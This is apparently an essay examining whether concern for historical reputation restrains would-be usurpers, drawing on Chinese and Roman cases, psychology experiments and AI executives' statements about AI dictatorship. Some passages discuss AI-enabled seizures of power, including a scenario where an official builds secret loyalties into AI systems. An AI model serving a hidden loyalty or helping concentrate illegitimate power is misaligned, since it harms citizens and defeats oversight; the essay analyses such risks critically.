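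Napoleon told Las Cases that he had ended anarchy and cleansed the Revolution of its crimes. He expected a historian could defend him on every charge. He said that dictatorship had been necessary and that his enemies had always attacked first. He also claimed he had meant to give France freer institutions once there was peace.

Napoleon's defence draws on all three beliefs: that the coup was a rescue, that the results justified his reign, and that later historians would see what his enemies could not. In his claim about freer institutions he goes further, asking posterity to excuse him on the strength of results that never happened. Nobody can check what he would have done if peace had come. He was also defending himself after his defeat, so his words are poor evidence of what he was thinking in 1799. But they do show that a usurper's account of himself may change little after he loses.

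### From a good result to a justified seizure

Mark Zuckerberg has credited Augustus's "really harsh approach" with two centuries of peace. Even if he and other admirers are right that later Romans lived better than people had during the civil wars, it would not follow that Augustus was justified in taking power.

To judge whether a seizure of power did good, we have to compare what followed with what would have happened without it, not with what came before. Vervaet argues that Augustus himself restarted the civil wars by destroying a compromise peace between Antony and Caesar's leading assassins. If so, part of his achievement was ending wars he had helped to restart. The compromise might have collapsed anyway, since Rome had suffered civil wars for decades, but that uncertainty also makes it hard for his admirers to claim that Rome would have been worse off without him.

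The seizure also has to have caused the benefit. A usurper may get credit for good harvests that came just after he took over, or for the work of able officials he inherited. This would be a particular problem after an AI-enabled power grab. If advanced AI brought new medicines and fast economic growth, it would probably have brought many of these benefits under a lawful government too. The usurper could look like the greatest benefactor in history because he happened to be in charge when they arrived.

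Even when a usurpation does real good, the people who benefit may not be the people it harmed. Cicero got nothing from the Roman peace. People born later can be glad of their own lives, but they cannot forgive Augustus on behalf of those he killed. Someone who judges acts only by their total results could reply that it does not matter who benefits if the gain is large enough. But they would still have to count every result, including the encouragement a successful usurper gives to the next one, which worried Machiavelli in the case of Romulus.

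### The gambler who stakes other people's lives

Another problem is that even when a seizure turns out well, the usurper could not have known that it would. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined choices of this kind in "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang 2018) traces the modern debate about moral luck to a symposium between Williams and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, published in 1976, but notes that Adam Smith had anticipated the problem in 1759.

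Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family, despite caring about their claims on him, to live where he thinks he can become a great artist. He cannot know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice, by giving the painter a basis for thinking that he was right to go. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* points out, Williams asks whether the choice was rationally justified before he asks whether it was morally justified.

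Williams adds qualifications that remove much of the support this view seems to give a usurper. He considers whether a moral rule could have justified Gauguin at the time he left. A rule that excuses great artists would be useless, because nobody yet knew whether he was one. A rule that excuses anyone who is convinced of his own greatness would reward "obstinacy and fatuous self-delusion". Williams thinks that requiring the conviction to be reasonable does not help much, and he asks whether Gauguin ought to have consulted professors of art. A leader who is convinced that he alone can save his country has the same difficulty. He might ask an AI adviser, but if he has made the system loyal to himself, its agreement is very weak evidence that he is right.

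Williams also distinguishes between kinds of failure. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends the painter's career, he is not justified, but he has not been shown to be wrong either. Only his failure as a painter could show that. Similarly, a usurper assassinated in his first week would not have been shown to be wrong, but one who governed badly for ten years would. This distinction is easy to abuse, since a failed ruler can always blame outside events, as Napoleon did when he said that his enemies had attacked first.

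In *Moral Luck*, Nagel says that someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime knows that he will be responsible for useless suffering if he fails, and that the outcome will justify him if he succeeds. He says the Decembrists, Russian officers who led their troops against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won and set up a constitutional government. Instead they failed, and bore some of the responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered.

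But Nagel thinks some acts are too wrong or too dangerous for any outcome to justify. He also thinks that even when a judgement depends on the outcome, anyone can say beforehand which results would justify the act and which would condemn it. Other people who know about a planned seizure can therefore weigh it in advance, without giving the planner's confidence special weight.

Nagel's revolutionary also faces an authoritarian regime. People living under an elected government have less to gain from its overthrow and more to lose. Nagel remarks in passing that peaceful reform might eventually have given the American colonists what they wanted. The possibility of peaceful reform counts much more heavily against a usurper where voters can still change the government.

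The clearest difference between the usurper and Gauguin is what they put at stake. Gauguin's gamble hurts his family, and Williams thinks they may have good reason to reproach him even if he becomes a great artist. The usurper gambles with the lives of millions of people who never agreed to it, and he gets much of the glory if he wins.

Lawful governments also risk lives without asking each citizen, as when they go to war, and a defender might cite this in reply. But these governments get their authority from rules that most citizens accept. Other people can also challenge their estimate of the odds beforehand and remove them from office afterwards, which a usurper prevents.

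The argument that doing nothing is also a gamble is harder to answer. Nathan Reeves, the official in Forethought's scenario who surrounds the White House with robots, believes that a war will start if he stands aside. If the danger is real and no lawful remedy is left, he has a serious case. But he had built secret loyalties into his AI systems long before the crisis, so for years nobody else could check whether his fears were reasonable.

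Judging such gambles only by their winners can make a bad bet look justified. Suppose that ten leaders each honestly believe they can save their country by seizing power. Each has a 30% chance of being right, and a success does 100 units of good while a failure does 100 units of harm. On average, three succeed and seven fail, for a net loss of 400 units. Each of the three can point to a country that is better off, and later generations may honour them as founders. But given their odds, none of the ten should have tried. A leader who studies only the three successes will also greatly overestimate the odds of success.

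### Hitler and Castro appeal to history

Unlike Augustus and Napoleon, Adolf Hitler had almost no record to point to when he stood trial in Munich in 1924 for a failed attempt to seize power the previous November. In his closing speech he said there could be no treason against the traitors of 1918, by which he meant the founders of the German republic. He told the judges that they could find him guilty a thousand times, but the goddess of the eternal court of history would tear up their verdict and acquit him.

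Fidel Castro made the same appeal in Cuba in October 1953, at his trial for leading an attack on an army barracks that July. The attack had failed and many of his followers were dead. Castro argued that the real usurper was Fulgencio Batista, who had taken power in a coup the year before, and he promised to restore the constitution of 1940. He ended by telling the court that it could condemn him, but history would absolve him.

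Hitler and Castro had opposing causes, and Castro had the better claim to be Nagel's revolutionary because he had attacked a dictatorship, whereas Hitler had attacked an elected government. But neither man was reporting a judgement that anyone had yet made, because there was no outcome to judge. At that stage, the deserving and the undeserving can both easily appeal to history, so the appeal shows how confident the speaker wants to sound but not whether he is right.

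Both were also trying to impress the judges and supporters outside the courtroom, so we cannot be sure that either believed what he said about history. If they did believe it, failure had not disgraced them in their own eyes. The simple model, however, assumes that a leader who fails always loses his good name. With even odds of success and a 10% chance that later generations condemn a success, it gave −50. If the leader expects them to overlook a failure too, the result rises to zero, and he no longer has a reputational reason to hold back.

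Both men got another chance. Hitler was out of prison by the end of 1924 and took power in 1933. Vervaet compares Hitler's methods with those of Augustus because Hitler used a supposed emergency to gain sweeping powers, had the parliament renew them, and left the old constitution formally in place. Castro overthrew Batista in 1959 and then ruled for more than four decades without restoring the competitive elections that the 1940 constitution provided for. Whatever later generations make of the rest of his record, Castro failed as badly as Augustus did on the test of whether a rescuer soon gives power to people who could use it against him.

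### How many dictators believed in a cause

Famous speeches are a poor guide to how common such convictions are, and obituaries offer a broader but cruder measure. One researcher read 695 Western newspaper obituaries of 297 dictators who had held power at some point between 1945 and 2008. He rated each dictator on a four-point scale, according to whether the dictator mainly wanted to carry out sincerely held ideas or mainly wanted power and wealth. Leaving out a few who seemed not to want power at all, 25% were rated very policy-seeking, meaning clearly driven by their ideas, and another 44% were rated relatively policy-seeking.

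The 25% figure is firmer than the 44%, which includes many people whose motives were mixed or unclear. A simpler count supports the same conclusion. The obituaries directly described some motive of principle for 43% of the dictators and a wish for power or wealth for only 16%. But sincere dictators are not necessarily decent. Pol Pot, a standard example of a dictator with strong ideological commitments, led a government that killed well over a million Cambodians.

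Obituary writers may be too kind to the dead, and journalists from Western papers may misread leaders from elsewhere. The researcher compared 15 of his ratings with detailed case studies and found no general tendency to exaggerate ideology, but that is a small sample. Some of the dictators inherited power or rose through a ruling party, so not all of them were usurpers.

The more serious problem for the argument from reputation is that the sample includes only people who obtained power, so it leaves out anyone stopped by fear of disgrace. The ratings also do not measure concern for legacy, since a dictator can care deeply about socialism or national greatness and not at all about his own name. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how many of these men expected posterity to thank them, though the figures do make it plausible that many had a cause they could cite to justify such thanks.

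Future usurpers might have weaker convictions than past ones. The same researcher suggests that dangerous routes to power, such as armed rebellion, deter people without strong convictions, while safer routes attract more opportunists. He found only a limited connection between dictators' motives and the type of regime they led, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, and AI made seizing a country much safer, a leader would no longer need a cause to get him through the attempt and could come up with a justification afterwards.

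## The view that the winner controls the record

A usurper who doubts that good results will excuse him may still not fear historians, because he expects to control what they write. Machiavelli thought Caesar owed part of his good name to writers who were afraid to criticise him. If rulers can reliably create that kind of fear, a leader who wants a good name can seize power and secure his reputation afterwards.

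To do this he has to control the record in four ways. He has to control who writes about him, usually by choosing the official historians and frightening everyone else. He has to control which documents survive, because a later historian can work from a diary its author never meant to publish. He has to control what people read, although a manuscript does him little harm while it stays hidden. He also has to make this control last after his death, when his successors may have no reason to protect him.

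In the simple model from the first section, control of the record lowers the chance that later generations condemn a successful seizure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would condemn it if they knew the truth, but they would honour the usurper if they believed his version. A leader with a 95% chance of success then has a reason to try once he is about 67% confident that his version will prevail. With only a 50% chance of success, the result is −40 even if he is certain that his version will prevail. Official historians are therefore most useful to a leader who is already likely to win.

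### Taizong reads his own history

Li Shimin, who ruled China as Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty from 626 to 649, came to power by killing two of his brothers. *The Ghosts of Xuanwu Gate* (Sun, 2026) summarises the official account. Li Shimin had won more battles for the new dynasty than anyone else in the family, but his father made the eldest son, Li Jiancheng, crown prince. In 626 a spy told Li Shimin that Jiancheng planned to have him murdered at a farewell banquet. Li Shimin accused Jiancheng and another brother, Li Yuanji, of plotting against him, and their father, the emperor, summoned all three to court.

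The next morning Li Shimin waited with nine followers inside the Xuanwu Gate, at the north of the palace. He shot Jiancheng dead with an arrow, and one of his generals killed Yuanji. The general, in full armour and carrying a spear, then found the emperor boating on a lake and said he had come to protect him. The emperor soon handed over command of the army, and two months later he gave up the throne.

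Court officials kept a diary of what each emperor said and did, and by custom the emperor didn't read it. Sun dates Taizong's first request to see it to 635, just after his father died. Two later conversations appear in the *Essentials of Government in the Zhenguan Era*, a collection of court discussions. The official Wu Jing compiled it about 80 years after Taizong's death, and the Chinese text is on Project Gutenberg.

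In 639 Taizong asked Chu Suiliang, who kept the diary, whether he could look at it to learn from his mistakes. Chu answered that officials recorded both good and bad so that rulers would not do wrong, and that he had never heard of an emperor reading the diary himself. Taizong asked whether Chu would write down his faults, and Chu said this was his job. Another official, Liu Ji, added that a ruler's faults are like eclipses, which everyone sees, and that if Chu failed to record them, the whole empire would.

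A year later Taizong asked Fang Xuanling, the minister who supervised the official history, why rulers could not read the history of their own time. Fang said that historians would be afraid of offending them. Taizong insisted, so Fang and his colleagues prepared an edited version. When Taizong reached the day of the killings, he found much of the language evasive. He reminded Fang that the Duke of Zhou, a revered statesman of antiquity, had punished his own rebellious brothers to save the dynasty, and that the nobleman Ji You had poisoned his brother to bring peace to the state of Lu. Taizong said that he had acted for the same reason, so the historians had nothing to hide. He told them to cut the evasive words and record directly what had happened.

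Taizong's order appeared to ask for more honesty, but he had also told the historians what the killings meant. He didn't deny the killings, and his minister Wei Zheng, who was famous for criticising him, praised the order as fair. But the historians now knew that he would read what they wrote, which was the danger Fang had described.

A usurper may not need to hide what he did if he can control the account of why he did it. Liu Ji's eclipse comparison fits the deaths of two princes at a palace gate, which nobody could have concealed for long, but not the alleged murder plot. Much of Taizong's excuse depends on the claim that Jiancheng meant to kill him at a banquet, and few people could have known whether that was true.

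Sun finds signs that historians treated Jiancheng unfairly. The official histories portray him as a talentless womaniser, but Wen Daya, a scribe at his father's court, described him leading troops and planning battles. Wen may have had reasons to flatter a crown prince. But the historian Sima Guang warned in the eleventh century that Taizong's historians could hardly have avoided exaggerating and covering things up, though he still used their accounts because he had nothing better.

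The distortion may go well beyond one day in 626. McMullen (2013), in *The Big Cats Will Play*, points out that a small group of court scholars shaped nearly everything we know about the reign. They concentrated on Taizong's discussions with officials like themselves, although he spent most of his time with other people. McMullen counts 86 times in Wu Jing's book that Taizong addressed his attendant officials as a group, fewer than four a year. Almost a quarter came in the first two years, and none came after 645. McMullen asks whether the scholars portrayed a wise emperor so successfully that nobody can now recover the violent and volatile man he was.

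He also thinks that these scholars sincerely believed in the ideal of government they attributed to Taizong. A ruler has much less need to threaten historians who already share his idea of a good ruler. Wu Jing may have done something similar. Song and Lin argue in *孝と忠と諫* ("Filial Piety, Loyalty and Admonishment") that his book seems to avoid the coup but tacitly defends it through its discussions of those three virtues. If they are right, we may know about Taizong's interference with the record only because Wu Jing didn't think the story discredited him.

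### Yongle erases his nephew's reign

Zhu Di, the third emperor of the Ming dynasty, tried to remove a reign from the record. His nephew, the Jianwen Emperor, had inherited the throne in 1398 and begun to strip his uncles of power. Zhu Di rebelled the next year, claiming to be restoring order. In July 1402 his army took the capital, Nanjing, and the palace caught fire. His nephew probably died in the fire, although rumours that he had escaped lasted for centuries. Within days Zhu Di took the throne as the Yongle Emperor.

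Chinese officials dated documents by the year of the emperor's reign title. Yongle abolished his nephew's title and extended that of his own father, the founder of the dynasty, to the end of 1402. The new dates made it appear that his father, who had died in 1398, had reigned for another four years and that Yongle had then succeeded him directly, without usurping anyone's throne.

He also altered the written record. After an emperor died, a history office compiled the Veritable Records of his reign, and the nephew's officials had already done this for the founder. Yongle had their work revised twice, and only the last version survives. In it he is a son of the founder's principal wife. That parentage would have strengthened his claim to the throne, but many historians doubt it. He also had officials sort more than a thousand memorials that people had sent to his nephew. They kept those about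 practical matters such as taxes and the army, and burned those that attacked Yongle.

Yongle had more trouble with a living writer, Fang Xiaoru, who was one of the most respected scholars in the country and had served the nephew throughout the war. Yongle wanted Fang to write the edict announcing his accession, since Fang's name on it would persuade other scholars to accept the new emperor. According to the *History of Ming*, which scholars compiled under the next dynasty, Yongle told Fang that he had only meant to imitate the Duke of Zhou, who had helped his young nephew, King Cheng, to rule. Fang asked where King Cheng was, meaning Yongle's nephew, and Yongle said that he had burned himself to death. Fang asked why the king's son or younger brother was not on the throne, and Yongle replied that this was a family matter. Fang threw down the brush and said that he would rather die than write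 the edict.

Yongle had him executed, along with many of his relatives and associates. In the most famous version, the punishment extended to ten categories of people connected with him, one more than the usual legal maximum, to include his students. Historians dispute this version, and Fang's admirers may also have embellished the dialogue. Yongle made it a capital crime to own Fang's writings, but a student secretly kept copies, which were later printed.

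The killing probably helped Yongle control the officials who watched it, since someone else wrote the edict and Yongle ruled for another 22 years. But it also gave his critics a martyr, and the story of the scholar who asked where King Cheng was is much easier to remember than a dispute about dates.

Yongle's own descendants began the slow return of his nephew's reign to the record. Within months of succeeding him in 1424, Yongle's son freed many surviving relatives of the executed officials. He reportedly called Fang and the others loyal ministers. During the sixteenth century, private historians wrote widely about the missing years, which they called the "expunged" period, a name that recorded their removal. In the 1570s the Wanli Emperor allowed shrines to the officials who had died for the nephew.

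In 1595, after officials petitioned him, Wanli restored the nephew's reign title. The events of those years were still to appear as an appendix to the founder's reign, but dated by the nephew's title. In 1644 a Ming court that had fled to Nanjing gave the nephew the full posthumous honours of an emperor, and the *History of Ming*, finished in 1739, gave him his own chapter.

Yongle's version therefore remained the official one for 193 years. It failed in the end even though every Ming emperor after him was his descendant. One likely reason is that later emperors wanted loyal officials, and Fang was a perfect example of loyalty to a reigning emperor. Wanli honoured Fang without calling Yongle a usurper. In 1538, another descendant had even raised Yongle's posthumous title to one normally reserved for founders. Someone who wants only to keep his own honours could find this case encouraging.

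### The historians of Qi

A ruler may also fail to control the record at the start, if he runs out of writers who will obey him. The standard Chinese example comes from the state of Qi in 548 BC. According to 5000yan's *Duke Jing of Qi*, the minister Cui Zhu won the previous duke's trust through military successes, then put that duke's son, Duke Zhuang, in power. He later had Duke Zhuang killed and replaced him with the duke's half-brother.

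The *Zuo Tradition*, an ancient chronicle, contains the story of what followed. The state's chief historian wrote that Cui Zhu had murdered his lord, and Cui Zhu killed him. The historian's younger brother and then another brother wrote the same words, and Cui Zhu killed them too. When a third brother wrote them, Cui Zhu let him live. A historian from the south had heard that the whole family was dead and set out with his bamboo strips to write the sentence himself. He turned back when he learned that it was already on record.

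Cui Zhu had nearly complete control of the state and still lost a dispute over one sentence about the duke's death. He could kill the writers, but their office passed to others who felt the same duty, and someone outside his reach was ready to replace them. Each killing also made the sentence more believable, because he would have had no need to kill anyone for writing it if the duke had not been murdered.

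But Cui Zhu gave up after killing three historians, and another usurper might not have. He could also have appointed a historian from a different family. Historians preserved this story, and they had an obvious interest in a tale about historians' courage. It is much better evidence of what they admired than of how they usually behaved when a minister threatened to kill them.

### Cremutius Cordus and the burned books

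Tacitus tells the best-known Roman story of this kind in the fourth book of his *Annals*. In AD 25, under the emperor Tiberius, the historian Cremutius Cordus was tried on "a new charge, now for the first time heard", in the translation that Classical Wisdom reproduces. He had praised Brutus and called Cassius the last of the Romans. Both men had helped kill Julius Caesar, who founded the family's power, 68 years earlier. Cordus's offence was admiring them, not insulting Tiberius directly.

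In the speech that Tacitus gives him, Cremutius says he is on trial for his words because he is innocent of deeds. He predicts that if the senate condemns him, people will remember him along with Brutus and Cassius, and Free Speech History's *25 AD* quotes him as saying, "I, too, shall not be forgotten." He then went home and starved himself to death. The senate ordered officials to burn his books, but people hid copies and later published them. Tacitus says this makes him want to laugh at the stupidity of those who believe that power in the present can erase the memory of a later age. He thinks punishing writers only adds to their authority.

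Wisse argues in *Remembering Cremutius Cordus* that the passage demonstrates the power it describes, because Tacitus shames Tiberius and honors Cremutius by telling the story. Readers 1,900 years later still know what happened. Wisse also notes that the next emperor, Caligula, allowed Cremutius's books to circulate again. Tiberius had died only twelve years after the trial, so the attempt to suppress the books barely outlasted his reign.

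Cremutius won less than Tacitus suggests, however. Quintilian, a teacher of rhetoric writing later in the first century, says that the passages that had harmed Cremutius were missing from the version people could read. Almost the whole work is now lost, and readers remember mainly that he was punished for what he wrote about Brutus and Cassius, not what he said about them. His name survives largely because Tacitus, a much better-known writer, wrote about him.

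Pressure on writers can also continue after the ruler who started it dies. Tacitus was writing about 80 years after Tiberius's death. Just before describing the trial, he complains that descendants of people Tiberius had punished or disgraced were still alive, and that even where a family had died out, people of similar character took an account of someone else's crimes as an attack on themselves.

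A ruler who burns books is much less likely to eliminate a work if many copies exist. Suppose his agents have a 90% chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others. They would probably destroy a work that survives in one copy, but if there are 20, they have only about a 12% chance of finding them all. Extra copies give less protection if one informer can betray several owners, or if the ruler can search much more effectively, as AI might allow.

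### The falsifications nobody knows about

We know about a falsified record only if the falsification at least partly failed, so these stories are weak evidence that the truth usually comes out. When a ruler succeeds completely, later historians repeat his account without knowing it is false.

We cannot work out how often rulers have falsified accounts of how they came to power from the number of false accounts that historians have exposed. If historians have exposed ten, rulers may have falsified only those ten, or they may have falsified a thousand and historians caught one in a hundred. Counting brave historians has the same problem. If the last brother in Qi had written that the duke died of a fever, we might now believe it, and nobody would tell a story about the brother's cowardice.

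Sceptics can abuse this argument by treating the lack of evidence for a successful cover-up as a sign of how good the cover-up was. The selection problem removes one reason for thinking that falsification usually fails, but it doesn't show that falsification usually works.

Historians can do somewhat better by looking at documents that survived by accident, such as papers buried in tombs or letters in a foreign archive. They could check how often these contradict an official account on points that nobody had doubted. Frequent contradictions would suggest that many other falsifications remain undiscovered. This method is also biased, because it works only where a ruler missed something, so it is less likely to catch the most thorough falsifiers.

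Most known cases also fall somewhere between success and failure. Taizong's killing of his brothers is well known, but the official account of the brothers' characters and plans is still the main one available. Yongle failed to erase his nephew from the record but kept his own place among the legitimate emperors. A leader who studied these cases would have little reason to expect complete control of the record, but he might reasonably hope to control the parts that matter most to his reputation.

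### What the effort to falsify implies

A ruler who didn't care what people thought of him would not bother to correct his historians. We have direct evidence that Taizong was thinking about posterity. In another passage that Project Gutenberg reproduces, from 635, he tells his ministers that he wants people who read the dynasty's history hundreds of years later to find its achievements splendid. Sun dates Taizong's first request to see the diary to the same year.

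Taizong seems to have understood what makes a ruler look good, including that publicizing criticism of himself could earn him praise. He refused to let an official publish his collected writings, saying that historians would record any policies that helped people, and that fine prose would only make later generations laugh at a bad ruler. When Wei Zheng sent him a list of ten ways in which his conduct had declined, he displayed it on a screen and gave a copy to the historians, so that readers in a thousand years would understand how a ruler and minister should behave.

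Taizong therefore appears to meet the first condition of the argument from reputation, that a leader cares how people will remember him. Yet he had killed his brothers and taken the throne. Either he didn't care enough in 626, or he believed he was acting in self-defence, or he expected to be able to justify himself later. The surviving evidence of his concern comes from years after the coup, so he may have begun to care only once he was secure and had something to explain.

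Yongle's case is weaker evidence of a legacy motive. He needed living officials and soldiers to accept him, and an edict in Fang's handwriting would have helped immediately. Revising the records protected his sons' claim to the throne as well as his own name. A usurper can falsify history for practical reasons without caring how later generations will judge him.

Falsifying the record can also make a bad reputation worse, because later readers may blame a ruler for lying as well as for seizing power. Suppose a successful usurper who is condemned loses 150 points instead of 100 if people discover that he falsified the record. The leader with a 95% chance of success would then need to be about 74% confident that his version will prevail, up from 67%. This would deter only someone who was already close to declining.

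Taizong also recognised usurpation when someone else committed it. In 643 he told his ministers that Yŏn Kaesomun, a strongman in the Korean kingdom of Goguryeo, had killed his king and seized the government, and that this was intolerable. The next year Yŏn sent him a gift of silver. Chu Suiliang, who had once refused to show Taizong the diary, advised him to reject the gift because Yŏn had murdered his lord, and Taizong agreed.

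## Do leaders act on how they will be remembered

Taizong took the throne by force and also cared about posterity, but his case alone can't show how often the wish to be remembered well changes what powerful people do. Researchers have tried to measure this wish in politicians and the public. Nobody seems to have measured it in the leaders of AI companies, so for them we have to rely on what they have said and how they have set up their companies.

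### Politicians and their legacies

*Political Legacies*, a working paper by Fong, Malhotra and Margalit (2017), concludes that the wish to leave a lasting legacy is a key motive of public officials. It draws on surveys of citizens and political elites, comments from online forums, thousands of former politicians' Wikipedia pages and a randomised experiment. Surveys are weak evidence for this, because an official who doesn't care about his legacy still has a reason to say he does, since it sounds better than admitting that he enjoys power.

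*Political Legacies* (2019), the version published in a journal, summarises the work more cautiously. It says that politicians have a strong interest in leaving a good legacy, because memories of them influence debates long after they leave office. But people often neglect things they have a strong interest in, such as their health.

In the working paper, Fong and colleagues distinguish hard legacies, which are lasting policies, from soft legacies, which are lasting public memories. A law can outlive any memory of who passed it. Only the wish for a good soft legacy could restrain a leader from seizing power illegitimately. Someone who mainly wants to have lasting effects has a reason to seize power, because a ruler nobody can remove can impose his plans on a whole country for decades. So knowing that officials want a lasting legacy isn't enough to tell whether the wish makes them safer or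 more dangerous.

The public also seldom remembers politicians for their policies. Fong and colleagues showed people the names of former presidents, congressional leaders and cabinet members, and asked what they remembered most about each. The *Online Appendix for Political Legacies* reports that, among people who remembered anything, about 56% of memories of presidents were biographical details, such as the offices they had held. Only 15.5% concerned policy, and 11% concerned a scandal or gaffe. For congressional leaders, policy made up just 4.4%. A president who hopes to be remembered for his achievements may well be disappointed, though the share for scandals suggests that disgrace is fairly memorable.

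The experiment tested whether a past politician's name still persuades people. Respondents ranked five arguments for a policy from weakest to strongest. Some respondents saw the name of Bill Clinton or Ronald Reagan attached to one of the arguments. Clinton's name might appear beside a good argument for balancing the budget (future generations should not have to pay for present spending) or a bad one (ordinary people will not balance their own budgets if the government doesn't). Other respondents saw his name in a debate about school uniforms, an issue people do not associate with him.

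Attaching a politician's name to an argument made it more persuasive, especially if the argument was bad, but only on issues that people associated with him. The appendix reports a different pattern among people from the opposing party. For them, the name raised a bad argument by 0.20 places on the five-place ranking and lowered a good one by 0.21, whether or not the issue was associated with him. These results are based on about 1,360 to 1,380 responses for each kind of argument.

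Given these results, politicians have a practical reason to want a good name, at least among their own supporters. But the experiment measured how citizens respond to a famous name, not whether any politician gave something up to protect his own reputation.

### Experiments with ordinary people

Psychologists have come closer to testing whether the legacy motive changes behaviour. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) surveyed 245 Americans online, entered each in a lottery for a $10 bonus, and asked how much of it they would give to an environmental charity if they won. People in the top quarter for legacy motives offered $3.41 on average, while those in the bottom quarter offered $1.75. The difference could mean only that generous people also tend to say they care about their legacy, so the researchers ran an experiment on another 312 people.

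Some of these people, chosen at random, spent about six and a half minutes writing a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a bonus to donate. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average and the others gave $2.31. The gap is about a third of the typical spread between individuals, which is usually considered a small to medium effect.

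It is less clear that concern for their reputation made the essay writers give more. The instructions asked them to think about ways they would help future generations, such as skills they would teach, and this may simply have made them feel generous. Afterwards they scored slightly higher on questions about legacy, such as whether they cared what future generations thought of them, but the researchers found only marginal evidence that this explained the larger donations. They also measured everything within minutes of the essay, so we do not know whether the effect would last a week.

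Reminders of death seem to work in a similar way. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and her colleagues tested their effect in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), which the Association for Psychological Science describes in a press release, *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*. In the first experiment, people entered a lottery for $1,000 and could promise part of any winnings to a charity for poor communities. Some had just read about an airplane passenger's death in a freak accident, and others a neutral story. The researchers told some that the charity would help people now and others that it would help people later.

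People tend to give less to others in the future than to others in the present. Those who had been reminded of death by reading about the accident did the reverse, giving more when the money would help people later. In the second experiment, people played the vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy, and chose how much to use now and how much to pass on. Those who had been thinking about death left more for future recipients, especially if they felt connected to them. However, other experiments have not always found that reminders of death make people more generous.

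The experiment with the imaginary vice-president is the closest of these to a decision the head of a company might face. But the participants were giving away hypothetical energy on behalf of a company they did not own.

In six other experiments, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, in *Leaving a legacy*, found that people thought more about their legacy, and felt more guilt and shame, when passing on burdens than when passing on benefits. This might restrain a leader who saw himself as leaving a dictatorship to later generations. But a leader who believes he is rescuing the state thinks he is leaving them a benefit, so he would probably feel much less guilt and shame.

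Syropoulos, Markowitz and Shrum, in *Perceived Responsibility, Legacy Motivation and Future Vividness*, studied 1,211 people and linked the legacy motive to environmentally friendly behaviour independently of a sense of responsibility to future generations. This makes it less likely that "legacy" is just another name for conscientiousness, but the study is correlational, so it does not show that the motive caused the behaviour.

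*The Legacy Motive* (2015), a review article, discusses how people use their ties to an organisation to build a legacy, and how this could make business decisions more ethical. The founder of an AI company has an unusually strong tie to it, which could make him careful with its reputation but also desperate if a government tried to break it up.

### From a small donation to a great prize

In all these experiments on giving, the choice that helped others was also the one that would look best to later generations, and it required little sacrifice from participants. None of the experiments tested whether the legacy motive stops people from taking a great prize they badly want, or offered a prize that could itself make them famous, as supreme power would.

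To tell whether this concern would stop a usurper, we would need to know how much power he would give up for a good name. In the simple model, a leader with a 95% chance of success and an 80% chance that later generations condemn him if he succeeds has a reason to try to seize power if holding it is worth more than about 108 points to him. If something like Zaval and colleagues' essay doubled the importance he gives to every part of his reputation, he would still have a reason to try if power were worth more than about 215 points.

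But if he thinks later generations have only a 10% chance of condemning him, caring twice as much about his reputation doubles his reason to try to seize power, from +31 to +62. Reminding a leader of his legacy may make him care more about how later generations will judge him without changing the judgment he expects.

In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found evidence that thinking about legacy may change people's behaviour only when they feel some control over what happens. Someone with a realistic chance of taking over a country would feel a great deal of control. If the finding extends to him, concern for his legacy could affect him more than it affects most people. It could discourage him from seizing power or encourage him to do it, depending on how he expects to be remembered.

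A better experiment would let people take something at other people's expense. Researchers could put a volunteer in charge of a shared fund and let him overrule the group and keep most of the money. They could tell half the volunteers that later groups would read a signed account of what they did. They could then raise the sum to find out how much money it takes before people stop worrying about the account. But no university could offer a prize comparable to control of a country, so the results might not hold for leaders.

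### Fear of someone else's dictatorship

OpenAI's founders were worried about dictatorship long before their systems could have helped anyone establish one. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that one aim of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

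Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis would create such a dictatorship. They therefore thought it would be a mistake to choose a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he wanted to. Sutskever also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman.

These emails are better evidence than most public statements, because the people who wrote them were probably not thinking about outside readers. They were still negotiating, though, and it helped their case to argue that Musk was asking for too much control. But Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control AGI, and even after working closely with him, they preferred a structure that would not depend on anyone's restraint.

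Altman has since given similar warnings in public. In August 2026, according to the news site News Anyway, he told the podcast *Relentless* that it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI, and described the main fight of the moment as "AI authoritarianism or liberty". OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject. It had signed an industry letter asking the government not to restrict AI models that anyone can download, although News Anyway notes that OpenAI keeps its own models proprietary.

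Other company heads have said they fear concentrated power. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", according to TIME. He thought it safest to distribute AI fairly equally, and pointed to open-source models, which his company Meta was releasing at the time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said almost every decision he made was "balanced on the edge of a knife". If his company built AI too fast, humanity might lose control of it, but if it built too slowly, authoritarian countries could win.

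Many of these fears concern what someone else might do. Musk feared Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared what Musk could become, and Amodei feared foreign governments. They may all have been sincere, and some of the fears may be well founded. But fear of a rival's dictatorship also gives a leader a reason to get more power first. In an emergency, it could persuade even someone who hates dictatorship to establish one as a temporary defence against a worse one. Nathan Reeves acted on a similar fear in Forethought's scenario.

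### How company heads describe their own power

At the TED conference in April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman about his own power (unofficial transcript, The Singju Post, 2025). Anderson showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts the people who hold it, and said that Musk thought it had corrupted Altman. He added that one could say the same of Musk.

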